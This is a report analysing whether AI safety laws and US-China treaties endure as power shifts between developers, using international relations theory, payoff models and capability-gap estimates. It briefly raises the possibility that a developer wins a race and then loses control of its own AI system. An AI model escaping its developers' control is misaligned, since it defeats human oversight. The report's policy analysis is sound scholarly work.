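# Whether AI safety regulation lasts when compliance no longer serves powerful developers

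## What it means for a safety rule to last

AI safety regulation consists of laws, treaties and public commitments that restrict how companies and states develop and release advanced AI, to prevent serious harm such as large-scale cyberattacks or the loss of human control over AI systems. A rule might require a company to test a model before releasing it, limit the computing power used to train it, or let outside inspectors into a data center. Complying with nearly all such rules means giving something up. A company that tests a model for two months releases it two months later, and a government that caps training gives up whatever benefits a larger model would have brought.

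Powerful developers accept the burdens of a safety rule while it also benefits them, perhaps by slowing a rival or reducing a danger they fear themselves. But in AI, their interests can change within months. The strongest developer may sign on to a rule that suits it and find a year later that the rule only holds it back.

In this report, a developer is a company that builds advanced AI, or a state that builds it or controls the companies that do. The leader is the developer with the most capable AI, and the follower is the one closest behind. Analysts usually measure the capability gap between them in months. A six-month gap means that the follower's best model today can do what the leader's best model could do six months ago. A power shift is a change over time in what each side could secure for itself without the rule. It often comes from a change in the gap, but it can also happen while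 the gap stays the same. For example, if AI became decisive in war, a six-month lead would be worth far more.

A safety rule lasts as long as it keeps developers doing things they would not do without it. Its text can stay in force after it stops having that effect. Some rules should end, however. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a study of how an AI treaty might wind down, distinguishes exit because the treaty has achieved its purpose from exit because a signatory wants to leave anyway. Only the second kind of exit means the rule has failed to last.

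### Companies under governments, states under nobody

A government can fine a company, deny it a license or take it to court, so a safety rule can bind a company that dislikes it. The company may still get around the rule by lobbying or moving. AI companies work across many jurisdictions, and a state may gain a competitive edge from lighter rules. For this reason, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) warn of a regulatory race to the bottom in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

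States have no such authority above them. Finke considers the pessimistic case, in which no signatory can switch off another's AI development, and concludes that the great powers would have little material reason to keep their word. They would comply mainly to protect their reputations, and it is uncertain how much reputation will matter once some states have advanced AI and others do not. A rule between states therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party must prefer to keep it, given how the others would respond to a breach.

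The two levels are connected because the government that compels the companies also competes at the upper level. If it believes that its safety law is making it lose a race against another state, it can stop applying the law.

In late 2026, most of the binding rules apply to companies. The European Union's AI Act was still a proposal when Tallberg and colleagues wrote, but it is now law. An amendment has postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (July 2026). The United States and its partners restrict sales of the most advanced chips, and the machines that make them, to China, as the Associated Press reported in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Nonbinding measures include the OECD's AI principles of 2019, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics of 2021, and the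 safety policies that AI companies write for themselves and can rewrite. A treaty between the United States and China to limit frontier development exists only as a set of proposals.

### Four payoffs

Most arguments about whether a rule will hold come down to how a party ranks four outcomes.

| Payoff | What the party does | What its rival does |
|---|---|---|
| C | complies | complies |
| T | breaks out | complies, and fails to answer in time |
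| R | races | races |
| S | waits | advances |

Each letter is the value of an outcome to one party, counting profit, security and the risk of disaster. Breakout means resuming restricted development, secretly or openly, to gain a decisive lead. R is also the party's outside option, which is what it would get if there were no rule. The leader and the follower each have their own four values, and much of the analysis below depends on how the two sets differ.

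Nobody can measure these values directly, and experts disagree about them. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects several of the competing views. Miles Brundage argues that rivalry already pushes companies to cut corners on safety, and that the consequences will grow as the technology advances. If he is right, R is low. Sarah Kreps thinks the greater danger is a long period in which states guess at each other's capabilities, so a faster and more open race could be more stable than a slow one, which would make R higher. James Fearon contends that even a state with huge AI-driven advantages could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If so, T is lower than it looks, and S is not ruinous.

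Karl Mueller adds that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whatever its real state. It must also depend on what they believe about the payoffs. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is months from a decisive weapon will act on the wrong value of S, and the rule will fail just as it would if the belief were true.

### Temptation to cheat, and no reason to stay

People who worry that an AI agreement will collapse often have one of two different situations in mind. In a cheating problem, a party would most like to break the rule if no one responded, but it prefers the rule to an open race (T > C > R). In a participation problem, the party would do at least as well with no rule (R ≥ C).

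Made-up numbers show why the difference matters. Let T be 5, C be 3 and R be 1, and suppose that the rival detects a breakout in time with probability p. "In time" means within the response window, the period a complying party has to detect and answer a breakout before it becomes decisive. A breakout caught in time turns into an ordinary race, so the cheat can expect

pR + (1 − p)T = 5 − 4p.

That is worse than complying whenever p is above one half. In general, cheating does not pay if

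p > (T − C) / (T − R).

This is a cheating problem, which detection and punishment can solve. Better inspectors raise the probability of catching a cheater, and a penalty for those who get caught lowers the probability needed to deter cheating.

If R rises to 3.5 and the other values stay the same, the required probability becomes 2 / 1.5, or about 1.33, which is impossible. Harsher penalties for cheating don't help, because the party can openly leave and collect 3.5 instead of the 3 it gets from complying.

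Remedies for a participation problem have to raise C or lower R. The follower can raise C by offering the leader money, chips or a share in the benefits of AI. This compensation has to cover the leader's shortfall of 0.5, so the follower will offer it only if the rule is worth more than that to the follower. Renegotiation raises C by loosening the terms. Outside pressure lowers R, for instance when third countries threaten to cut trade with anyone who leaves.

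Strengthening verification, the means by which parties check on each other, can undermine an agreement. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that military and civilian AI are deeply entangled and often do the same things, so inspectors would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets. That exposure is a drawback of complying, so it reduces C. If inspections are intrusive enough, a party that was only tempted to cheat may no longer want the rule at all.

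### How a rule ends

A safety rule can end through secret violation, open withdrawal, expiry, rewriting, or going unenforced while it is still formally in force. Verification targets secret violation. The other ways are mostly lawful, or at least don't have to be hidden.

International law restricts open withdrawal from treaties. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, a state may leave as the treaty itself provides or with the consent of all the parties. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state may leave without that consent only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. There is a narrow exception for a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the duties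 that remain. Finke suggests that an AI treaty might meet this test if a state outside it gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. That is possible, but a shift that negotiators had argued over at length before signing would be hard to call unforeseen.

The law determines whether an exit is legitimate, but an exit can happen either way. The United Nations does not recognize North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, as Finke notes, but North Korea has nuclear weapons.

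Finke expects a rule with an expiry date to cause trouble before that date. Developers who are confident that nobody will renew the rule can spend its last months preparing to speed up development once it lapses, and everyone with a stake in the renewal decision knows when to lobby. Rewriting may weaken a rule or keep it useful. Some proposals build in rewriting through a relaxation condition, which loosens the limits once an agreed test is met. Postponement, as with the AI Act's high-risk duties, is also a form of rewriting.

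Of the ways a safety rule can end, non-enforcement is the hardest for outsiders to detect, because the regulator stops opening cases without anyone withdrawing from the rule or amending it. This is a particular danger for rules that bind companies, because the government may lose interest in them before the companies do.

### What can change after the signing

Four changes do most of the damage, and any design for a lasting rule has to cope with each of them.

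If the leader pulls further ahead, racing looks much like winning, so the leader's R rises toward its T and it has a participation problem. The follower's R falls at the same time, so it wants the rule more but has less to offer in return.

Alternatively, the follower may catch up. Its own R then rises, the leader's falls, and the follower becomes more likely than the leader to leave. Near parity also raises the stakes of cheating, because a breakout of two or three months could decide who leads. The party that catches up may be an outsider. Finke imagines a lagging state that never signed the treaty but acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit, which puts it roughly level with the leading members. Every member that keeps complying then risks S.

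A third possibility is that what the rule controls comes to matter less. Many proposals cap compute, the chips and data centers used to train and run AI. Finke points out that such a cap does not stop progress, because better data and algorithms keep making models more capable on the same hardware. All parties could obey the cap while the danger it was meant to contain kept growing. A breakout would also need fewer chips, which makes it easier to hide.

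Finally, a party may come to want something else, even if the capability gap stays the same. An election might bring in a government that ranks AI risk lower, or a company's investors might come to depend on the next release. Finke expects a state's view of AI's risks and benefits to change faster than its views in other fields of policy, and so expects signatories to insist on a way out.

### The gap between the United States and China

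The best single estimate for late 2026 is that leading Chinese models trail leading American ones by about six months. The source is informal, a reply in the LessWrong thread *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026), but the arithmetic is simple. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on October 23, scores 162 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. An American model, GPT-5.5 Pro, first passed that score on April 23. A lag measured this way is smallest on the day of a Chinese release and grows until the next one.

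Other estimates of the gap vary, some longer and some shorter. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. NDTV reported in August that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

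A gap in scores can also be converted into time. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from an American think tank, puts Claude Fable 5 at 163 on Epoch's index and Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 at 158. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point gap equals a little over four months of progress.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, by contrast, called the gap "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March (Business Today, 2026). But a model that scores slightly lower can still be several months behind, and months are the more useful unit for a rule about who may build what and when.

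The gap differs by field as well. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that in July 2026 Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. By November, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote in a joint report that the assumed six-month American lead no longer held in cybersecurity. Their evidence was an American developer's finding that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits about as well as a US model from five months earlier. The chairmen were pressing for action against Chinese models, and five months is close to six. Still, a rule on cyber capabilities would face a different gap from a rule on AI in general.

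SCSP, reading approximate values off Epoch's chart, estimates that the gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and then widened to about nine by November 2025. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that the gap was "narrow and fragile." If an agreement signed in early 2025 had assumed near parity, that assumption would have been false by the end of the year.

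All these figures describe the gap while both countries are racing to develop AI. Abu Baker infers from it that American companies could slow down for, say, a month without losing the lead. But tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the relevant gap is the one that would exist if the United States did slow down. China develops some of its AI capability itself and gets some from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). The part that derives from American models should grow more slowly if American progress slows. Nobody knows how large that part is, and SCSP concedes that benchmark scores alone cannot separate it from China's own engineering.

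Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that months are the right measure of the American advantage. Parrack argues that the real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, which speeds up research as AI systems take over more of the work. Waiting would then be less dangerous for the United States than a six-month lead implies, because it could recover lost ground. An open race would also be more attractive, which would raise the leader's R.

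## The realist argument that rules follow power

Realism is a theory of international relations that explains what states do mainly by the distribution of power among them. Realists doubt that a rule can bind a powerful state that no longer wants to comply. If they are right, an AI safety rule will last as long as it suits the strongest states, and better drafting will do little to make it last longer.

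Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, builds the argument from five assumptions: no authority stands above states, every state can do the others some harm, no state can be certain what the others intend now or later, states want above all to survive, and they think strategically about how to do it. No single assumption makes states aggressive, but together they give each state reason to fear the others and to seek as much power over them as it can get. The strongest states then write international rules that keep or enlarge their share of power. Mearsheimer concludes that these rules "largely mirror the distribution of power" and have minimal influence on what states do.

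Realists accept that rivals make deals. Mearsheimer cites the arms control agreements of the Cold War, which he says roughly reflected the balance of power between the superpowers and satisfied their worries about cheating. So a realist can expect the United States and China to sign an agreement on AI. Its terms would match their relative strength when they signed, and the agreement would become harder to sustain once that strength changed.

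Mearsheimer names two obstacles to cooperation: cheating and relative gains, meaning what a party gains compared with its rival. Cheating is most dangerous in military affairs, where new weapons can shift the balance of power so fast that the cheating side inflicts a decisive defeat. An AI breakout poses the same danger.

### Relative gains, revision and hostility

In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, Grieco (1988) argued that theorists who put their hopes in institutions had misunderstood how anarchy, the absence of any government over states, discourages cooperation. Grieco's later book, *Cooperation among Nations*, calls states "defensive positionalists". They turn down ventures that would benefit everyone because a partner might benefit more.

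Suppose a cap on training runs is set at the level the leader has already reached. The leader gains 2 from the lower risk of an accident. The follower gains 4, because it gets the same safety and can also keep growing until it reaches the cap. A leader that cares only about its own gain accepts the cap. But if it also subtracts its rival's extra gain, multiplied by a weight k, it values the cap at 2 − 2k and refuses whenever k is above 1. Inspections wouldn't change that decision, because the leader objects to the follower's larger gain even when both comply.

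Grieco's argument works even if power never shifts. Gilpin (1981), in *War and Change in World Politics*, considers what happens when it does. He argues that institutions mainly reflect the interests of their more powerful members, so members that gain relative power try to revise the rules. They continue until the disadvantages of further change would equal its benefits. A state may also start seeking changes because they have become easier to make, even if it has grown no stronger.

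In Gilpin's account, a rule can lag behind changes in power. If the rule is difficult to revise, a small change in relative capabilities won't justify the effort. Gilpin also grants that institutions, once in place, operate by their own logic. He presents the theory as a way to understand political change and doesn't claim that it can predict when change will come.

Colin Gray, a strategist who wrote about arms control from the 1970s on, gave his book *House of Cards* (1992) the subtitle *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. In a foreword to Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, Keith Payne summarizes the idea that arms control fails while states are hostile and becomes possible once hostility fades. States therefore get limits on weapons when they need them least. On this view, Washington and Beijing would easily agree on an AI treaty once they had stopped fearing each other, but the treaty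 would be of little use by then.

Taken literally, Gray's claim is too strong. Mearsheimer's own examples of working deals come from the Cold War, when the signatories were about as hostile as two states at peace can be. But Gray is right that if states sign and keep treaties mostly when relations are already improving, a long list of successful treaties is weak evidence of how one would fare under strain.

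### Why the rising side cannot promise restraint

A bargain can also collapse before power shifts, because one side sees the shift coming. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, asks why two sides sometimes fight even though, because war is destructive, some peaceful settlement would always leave both better off. He argues that they can fail to settle even when neither is misinformed, because the side growing stronger cannot credibly promise to honor the settlement later.

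In Powell's model, two parties share a benefit worth 1 in each period. Each values a benefit one period away at δ times what it would be worth now, where δ is below 1, so the whole stream is worth B = 1/(1 − δ). Either party can use force to lock in a share of the stream, but doing so destroys part of it. M₁ is what the rising party could lock in, and M₂ is what the declining party could.

1. In the current period, the most the rising party can hand over is the whole benefit, 1.
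2. From the next period on, it can always take M₁(next) by force. Nobody will believe a promise that leaves it with less.
3. So the most it can credibly offer is 1 + δ[B − M₁(next)].
4. If the declining party can lock in more than that today, it acts today.

Rearranging the terms gives the condition for a breakdown:

δM₁(next) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)]

The left side is how much the rising party's outside option grows, with the later value discounted. The right side is the surplus, or what the bargain creates beyond what the two parties could secure on their own. No bargain holds if the outside option grows by more than the surplus.

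In this example, a period is a year and δ is 0.9, so the stream is worth 10. A breakdown destroys a fifth of it and leaves 8 for the winner. The follower, which is the rising party, would win today with probability 0.3, so its outside option is 2.4 and the leader's is 5.6. The surplus from avoiding a breakdown is 10 − 8 = 2.

| | Stable case | Unstable case |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's chance of winning next year | 0.5 | 0.7 |
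| Its outside option next year | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| The same, discounted to today | 3.6 | 5.04 |
| Growth from today's 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.64 |
| Surplus | 2 | 2 |
| Most the follower can credibly offer the leader | 6.4 | 4.96 |
| What the leader can lock in today | 5.6 | 5.6 |

In the stable case, the leader does better by keeping the bargain, even though it knows its advantage is shrinking. In the unstable case, it acts now instead of keeping it. The follower would promise the leader more than 5.6, but the leader cannot believe the promise, so both end up worse off.

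Whether the bargain survives depends on how fast power shifts as well as how far. Suppose the follower's chance took three years to climb from 0.3 to 0.7. The follower could offer all the benefits of those three years, which would make its best offer worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + (0.729 × 4.4), or about 5.9. That is more than 5.6, so the bargain survives the same total shift.

How much a breakdown destroys matters even more. For very patient parties, Powell's condition for a breakdown reduces to Δ > d/(1 − d), where Δ is the rise in the stronger-growing side's chance of winning and d is the fraction destroyed. If a breakdown destroys a fifth of the stream, the bargain can withstand a shift of 25 percentage points. If it destroys only 5%, a shift of about five points can end the bargain, and if it destroys half or more, no shift can. People who disagree about how destructive an AI race would be will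 therefore also disagree about how long a rule against racing would last.

Powell applies the same condition to first-strike advantages. Suppose moving first adds f to a party's chance of winning and moving second subtracts f. A party that waits lets its rival move first, and among patient parties peace breaks down if 2f(1 − d) > d. If a fifth of the stream is at stake (d = 0.2), an f just above 0.125 is enough. Two AI developers that are almost level might face this problem even if the underlying gap between them did not change, provided a few months' head start were decisive.

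Another version concerns bargaining over sources of power. For example, a follower that compensates the leader with chips strengthens the leader's bargaining position the next year. Building on a model by James Fearon, Powell finds that small concessions need not cause a breakdown. A breakdown is guaranteed only if a single concession raises the recipient's chance of winning by at least d/(1 − d). Compensation in small installments is therefore safer than one large transfer.

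Powell also describes how peace can fail without a shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a state may come to think that eliminating the threat would be cheaper. President Eisenhower considered this in 1953, writing to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. An AI agreement could impose a similar burden if each party had to stay ready to respond to a breakout for as long as the agreement lasted.

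Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) point out that this theory does not explain how fighting would solve the commitment problem. If the leader wrecked the follower's data centers and the follower rebuilt them in two years, both would be back where they started. Acting early makes sense only if it secures a lasting advantage. Fearon argues that AI will not make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed state, so that advantage may be smaller than a worried government assumes.

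### What realists should expect of AI rules

A theory is hard to refute if it predicts trouble both when the gap widens and when it closes. For example, Mearsheimer reported in 1994 the realist view that, with the Soviet Union gone, NATO had to "either disappear or reconstitute itself". NATO later admitted much of Eastern Europe, which a realist can count as reconstitution. Realist predictions about AI are testable only if they specify who will act and what they will do.

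If the gap between leader and follower widens, the leader is the rising party. Gilpin's argument implies that it would demand looser limits for itself or tighter ones for everyone else, and would leave the agreement if it were refused and could do better by racing. Powell's implies that the follower has a reason to act early, by theft, sabotage or a secret breakout, before it falls too far behind. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state that thinks a rival is close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent may feel an "imperative to strike first".

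The prediction about the leader would be wrong if the leader doubled its lead in a year and still obeyed a limit that went against its interests, on the original terms and without compensation. Obeying a rule it would have followed anyway would not be evidence against realism.

Dodge describes a case that seems to count against the claim that rules follow power. The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, yet the United States has kept to the treaty's terms for decades while, according to Dodge, its adversaries ran active nuclear testing programs. Dodge considers this a mistake. The case does not refute the claim, however, because the United States had already carried out more nuclear tests than any other country, so a halt to testing helped to preserve its advantage.

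If the gap closes, the leader is the declining party. Caution that was safe with a twelve-month lead might lose it first place with a two-month lead, so realists should expect it to stop restraining itself. Or it might act early, for instance by racing for a decisive advantage or cutting off the follower's supply of chips while it still can. Realists should also expect the follower to start demanding changes to any rule written when it was weak.

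A leader that kept delaying its models or admitting inspectors as the follower drew level, although it was free to stop, would count against the realist argument. So would a follower that caught up and left an unfavorable rule alone. A leader that signed a new treaty as its lead shrank would prove nothing either way, since Mearsheimer expects powerful states to use rules to protect their position. The test would be whether it still complied after losing the lead.

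Timing could help to separate Powell's mechanism from Gilpin's. Gilpin expects pressure for revision after power has shifted. In Powell's model, a bargain can collapse as soon as one side expects a large shift, so a rule might fail as soon as forecasts of AI progress change, even if the gap in power has not. If a government expected a large, sudden shift and did nothing, that would count against Powell, unless it also thought a race would be ruinous. Researchers cannot directly observe the surplus from avoiding a race, so they would have to estimate it beforehand. Otherwise anyone could explain away a failed prediction by deciding afterward that the surplus must have been large.

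### The case against AI safety treaties

Mearsheimer (2026) argues in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* that great-power competition is endemic to the modern system of states. This competition doesn't mean constant war. India's World notes in a summary of the article that the United States and the Soviet Union competed intensely without fighting each other directly.

In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (2025), Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, apply the realist argument to AI. They believe the United States would be foolish to accept binding limits while it leads, because other countries would use the time to catch up or even race ahead. They argue that states cheat when they see a threat to their security or prosperity, and that cheating would be hard to detect with AI. Nuclear inspectors could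 look for scarce or bulky components, but AI inspectors would probably need deep access to models, datasets and proprietary code, which rivals are very unlikely to grant.

The worry about monitoring is serious, but the argument as a whole needs an exception to its own rule. If every state cheats once a treaty becomes inconvenient, the United States can cheat too, and signing does little to restrict it. A treaty holds back the United States only if the country complies while others cheat. Dodge asserts this about arms control, writing that the United States follows treaties to the letter while its adversaries ignore them. Realism gives no reason to expect such a difference, because Mearsheimer's five assumptions apply to every state. The explanation would have to be domestic, perhaps involving the courts or legislature.

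McBride and Thierer also start from a low estimate of the danger. They consider fears about AI and democracy overblown, and think AI is unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats. If they are right, countries would gain little from a safety treaty, and even a small shift in power could end it. Someone who thinks the danger is greater could accept everything McBride and Thierer write about international anarchy and still favor a treaty. Their assessment of the danger dates from January 2025, before the July 2026 tests in which the best American models completed most of a simulated network attack.

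Vaynman and Volpe share the worry about intrusive inspections but propose an alternative that a realist might find more plausible. Leading states and companies would form a cartel to enforce standards, such as watermarks or distinct hardware, that let others distinguish military AI from civilian AI. Companies would join because governments would pay more for compliant products and shut noncompliant companies out of valuable markets. The cartel would serve its strongest members from the start, but it would still be vulnerable because a member that got far enough ahead might no longer need the others.

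### Cooperation as self-help

Some realists reach a more hopeful conclusion from similar premises. In *Realists as Optimists* (1994), Glaser argued that cooperation can be the best form of self-help. A state that races may lose, and its buildup may frighten its rival into racing harder. A selfish state should therefore accept limits when racing looks more dangerous than being cheated. AI adds another reason for caution, because a developer could win the race and then lose control of its own system. If both governments believed that a race would destroy at least half of what they were competing for, Powell's condition for patient parties would never be met.

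In a response to Glaser's later book *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010), Mearsheimer objected that the theory is normative, setting out how states should act without explaining how they do act. Powell's model of domestic politics suggests one reason states might not act as they should. The faction in power may choose a war that is bad for the country if winning would improve its own chances of staying in office. A government could likewise abandon an AI safety rule to improve its chances of staying in office, even if the country would be safer keeping it.

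Duncan Snidal addresses the relative-gains argument more directly in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991). He agrees that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two parties, but finds that it matters much less when there are more. In the training cap example, the leader gained 2 and the follower 4, so the leader fell behind by 2. If there is also a third developer that gains nothing, the leader's rivals gain 2 on average. The leader gains the same amount, so it no longer falls behind the average and accepts the cap however heavily it weighs relative gains.

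Grieco replied in a published exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), that Snidal's assumptions avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it. For AI, how much relative gains matter depends on whom the leader compares itself with. If the US government worries almost entirely about China, the two-party case applies, however many other countries build AI. Companies near the frontier have several close rivals, so relative gains should be less of an obstacle to a rule among companies than to a treaty between the United States and China.

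## The institutionalist argument that rules can outlast the interests behind them

Realists can explain why a strong state drops a rule it no longer likes more easily than why it keeps complying. The United States followed the Bretton Woods monetary rules for some years although they restricted its freedom of action, and broke them only on August 15, 1971. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) used such cases to argue that cooperation can outlast the decline of the dominant state that set it up.

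Institutionalists agree with realists that states are selfish and that no authority stands above them, but they add that rules and organizations change what a selfish state finds worthwhile. They call the rules in one field of policy, and the expectations that form around them, a regime. *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) places regimes between basic causes, such as power and interests, and the behavior of states. Power still matters a great deal on this view, but a change in power need not produce an equal or immediate change in behavior.

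### Repeated dealing

A state that breaks a rule this quarter may want its rival's cooperation next quarter. To put numbers on this, let C (both comply), T (a breakout) and R (an open race) now be payoffs for a single period, with later periods discounted by δ as in Powell's model. A party that complies for good gets

C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1 − δ).

If it breaks out, it collects T once. Its rival then stops complying and both race from then on, so the party gets

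T + δR / (1 − δ).

Complying is at least as good as breaking out when

δ ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

If C is 2.5 and T is 3.2, the weight a party must place on the future depends on how well it would do in a race.

| Value of racing (R) | Required weight on the future (δ) |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.7 / 2.2 = 0.32 |
| 2.2 | 0.7 / 1.0 = 0.70 |
| 2.5, the same as C | 0.7 / 0.7 = 1, which no party reaches |

A leader moves down this table as it pulls ahead. In the first row, even a fairly shortsighted government keeps the rule. In the last row, the threat to go back to racing no longer deters the leader, because it would be just as happy to race.

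The weight a government puts on the future, δ, depends on both its patience and how likely the parties are to keep dealing with each other. If a government discounts the next quarter by 5% and sees a one-in-three chance that the relationship will end before then, its δ is about 0.63, so it complies in the first row of the table and breaks out in the second.

The calculation also assumes that there will be a next round. Keohane notes that force is of little use among the countries he studies, which helps ensure that no sudden violent act ends the game. That may not be true of AI. If a breakout gave one side a decisive lead, the victim could not punish it afterward, and the cheat would not comply however much it valued future gains.

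### Information

Regimes can support repeated dealing by exposing breaches sooner. If a breach goes unnoticed for n periods, the violator collects T in each one, and the condition becomes δⁿ ≥ (T − C) / (T − R). A delay of three periods raises the required δ from 0.32 to 0.68 in the first row of the table, and from 0.70 to 0.89 in the second.

Keohane considers information the most important thing that regimes provide. Members get a standard for judging each other, regular meetings, and often a secretariat that gives everyone the same facts. Their officials get to know one another, and some see other governments' supposedly confidential documents. Potential partners discount a secretive government's promises because they cannot tell how firmly it supports a deal. When a government is open, outsiders who hear many conflicting voices may doubt that its leaders can deliver what they promise.

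Once R reaches C, faster detection no longer deters anyone. Shared evidence could still change a government's mind if it overestimates R, for example because it underestimates how close its rival is or how likely racing is to cause an accident. If its estimate is right, something other than the rule itself has to keep it complying.

### Ties to other agreements

Keohane accepts that a selfish government would abandon an isolated regime as soon as it had a better alternative. But governments belong to many regimes at once, and breaking the rules of one can hurt them in the others. In his example, a government wants to protect its makers of nuts and bolts with import quotas, but holds back because breaking the trade rules might make it harder to sell semiconductors abroad.

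This mechanism can work even when a party would rather race. If R rises to 2.6, slightly above C, and a breach lowers the leader's payoff from its other dealings by 0.5 per period, racing is worth only 2.1. The leader then complies if its δ is at least 0.7 / 1.1, or about 0.64.

However, somebody has to impose that loss, and retaliation also hurts the states that carry it out. When Keohane wrote, members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar trade agreement, had used its provisions for retaliation only once, and ineffectively. He considers reputation more important, because a rule-breaker loses future deals without anyone having to organize a punishment. Philip Heymann, whom Keohane cites, adds that reputation protects a rule only if breaches are not secret and the others can still retaliate effectively. A leader in AI might get so far ahead that the others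 no longer can. Reputation also deters cheating more than withdrawal, since a state that leaves under an exit clause has not broken its word.

AI rules have few ties of this kind so far. Tallberg and colleagues describe them as a regime complex, meaning overlapping arrangements with no central institution and mostly nonbinding rules. In other fields, states have exploited such complexes by taking each issue to the forum that suits them best. A powerful developer could do the same with AI and escape a rule without formally withdrawing from any arrangement.

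### The cost of a replacement

Agreements are hard to make. The economist Ronald Coase argued that a laundry could pay a neighboring paint factory to stop covering its washing in soot if the law was clear, both sides had perfect information, and bargaining took no money or effort. Keohane points out that world politics meets none of these conditions. States therefore value a regime that already works, and may keep one that none of them would choose today.

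For example, suppose the leader would gain 0.1 more per period by racing than by complying, but leaving would destroy a regime it expects to need again, and replacing that regime would mean a one-time loss of 1. With a discount factor δ of 0.8, the extra gains are worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5 in total, so the leader stays. If the extra gain rises to 0.3 per period, the total is 1.5 and it leaves. The prospect of this loss can thus keep a rule in place during a small or temporary shift in power, but it has no effect on a leader that expects to stay ahead permanently and never want the rule back.

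Keohane also draws on Oliver Williamson's model of cooperation among a few large firms, which has two stable states, one with high cooperation and one with low. Firms need much better conditions to reach high cooperation than to maintain it. If regimes behave the same way, states might keep an AI agreement under conditions in which they could not have negotiated it.

### How long the lag lasts

All this suggests that rules should change later than power does. In *The Demand for International Regimes*, Keohane (1982) had already objected that theories tying strong regimes to a single dominant state could not explain such lags, or why some institutions in a field outlast others. In *Regimes and the Limits of Realism*, Krasner (1982) reached a similar conclusion from the realist side. He contrasted a realism that treats states as colliding billiard balls with one that treats power and its surroundings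 as tectonic plates, where strain can build for a long time before anything moves.

Krasner also argued that regimes can feed back into power. As Haas explains in *The Enduring Relevance of International Regimes*, a regime's rules may themselves shift the balance of power as they operate. A cap on training runs would do this if it held the leader in place while the follower caught up, narrowing the gap that determines whether the leader still wants the cap.

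For AI, the lag may be short. Keohane expected a long one for money and trade because the postwar regimes were highly developed by historical standards, with extensive networks of officials in regular contact. A new AI agreement would have nothing like that in its first year, and the gap could move within that year, as it did during 2025.

A rule can also lose its effect while its text stays the same. Keohane observes that American protectionism in the 1970s and early 1980s mostly took the form of "voluntary export restraints", in which foreign producers agreed to sell less. These got around GATT's restrictions without directly violating its explicit prohibitions. He rightly takes this as a sign that governments cared about the rules, but the restraints still limited trade. A developer could similarly get around a safety rule without directly violating it by dividing one large training run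 into several that each fall just under a legal limit.

### A leader that ties its own hands

G. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) examines why a state at the height of its power would accept limits. It covers the settlements after the major wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945, and after the Cold War. The winner can dominate other states, abandon them, or bind itself through institutions that give them a say. Binding itself makes its lead less threatening, so other states resist less. It also lets the winner lock in terms it likes while it is still strong enough to get them.

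In this report's terms, Ikenberry argues that R is lower than a leader's raw strength suggests, because others will fight an unrestrained leader. An AI leader that raced ahead could face espionage, sabotage or a coalition of rivals. It might do better to admit inspectors and limit its military uses of AI in return for the others accepting its lead. This reasoning still holds if the gap widens, as long as the others can harm the leader and the leader believes they can.

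Other states must also believe that the leading state cannot easily abandon the rules. The United States broke the Bretton Woods system in 1971, even though it had been the system's main architect. Ikenberry thinks democracies can bind themselves more credibly than other states, since outsiders can observe and influence their decisions. His strongest case is the order that the United States built with its allies after 1945, whereas a deal between the United States and China would involve only one democracy and no alliance.

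### Defenders at home

A determined government can keep R below C for a company by punishing it for breaking the law, but we still need to explain why the government would stay determined.

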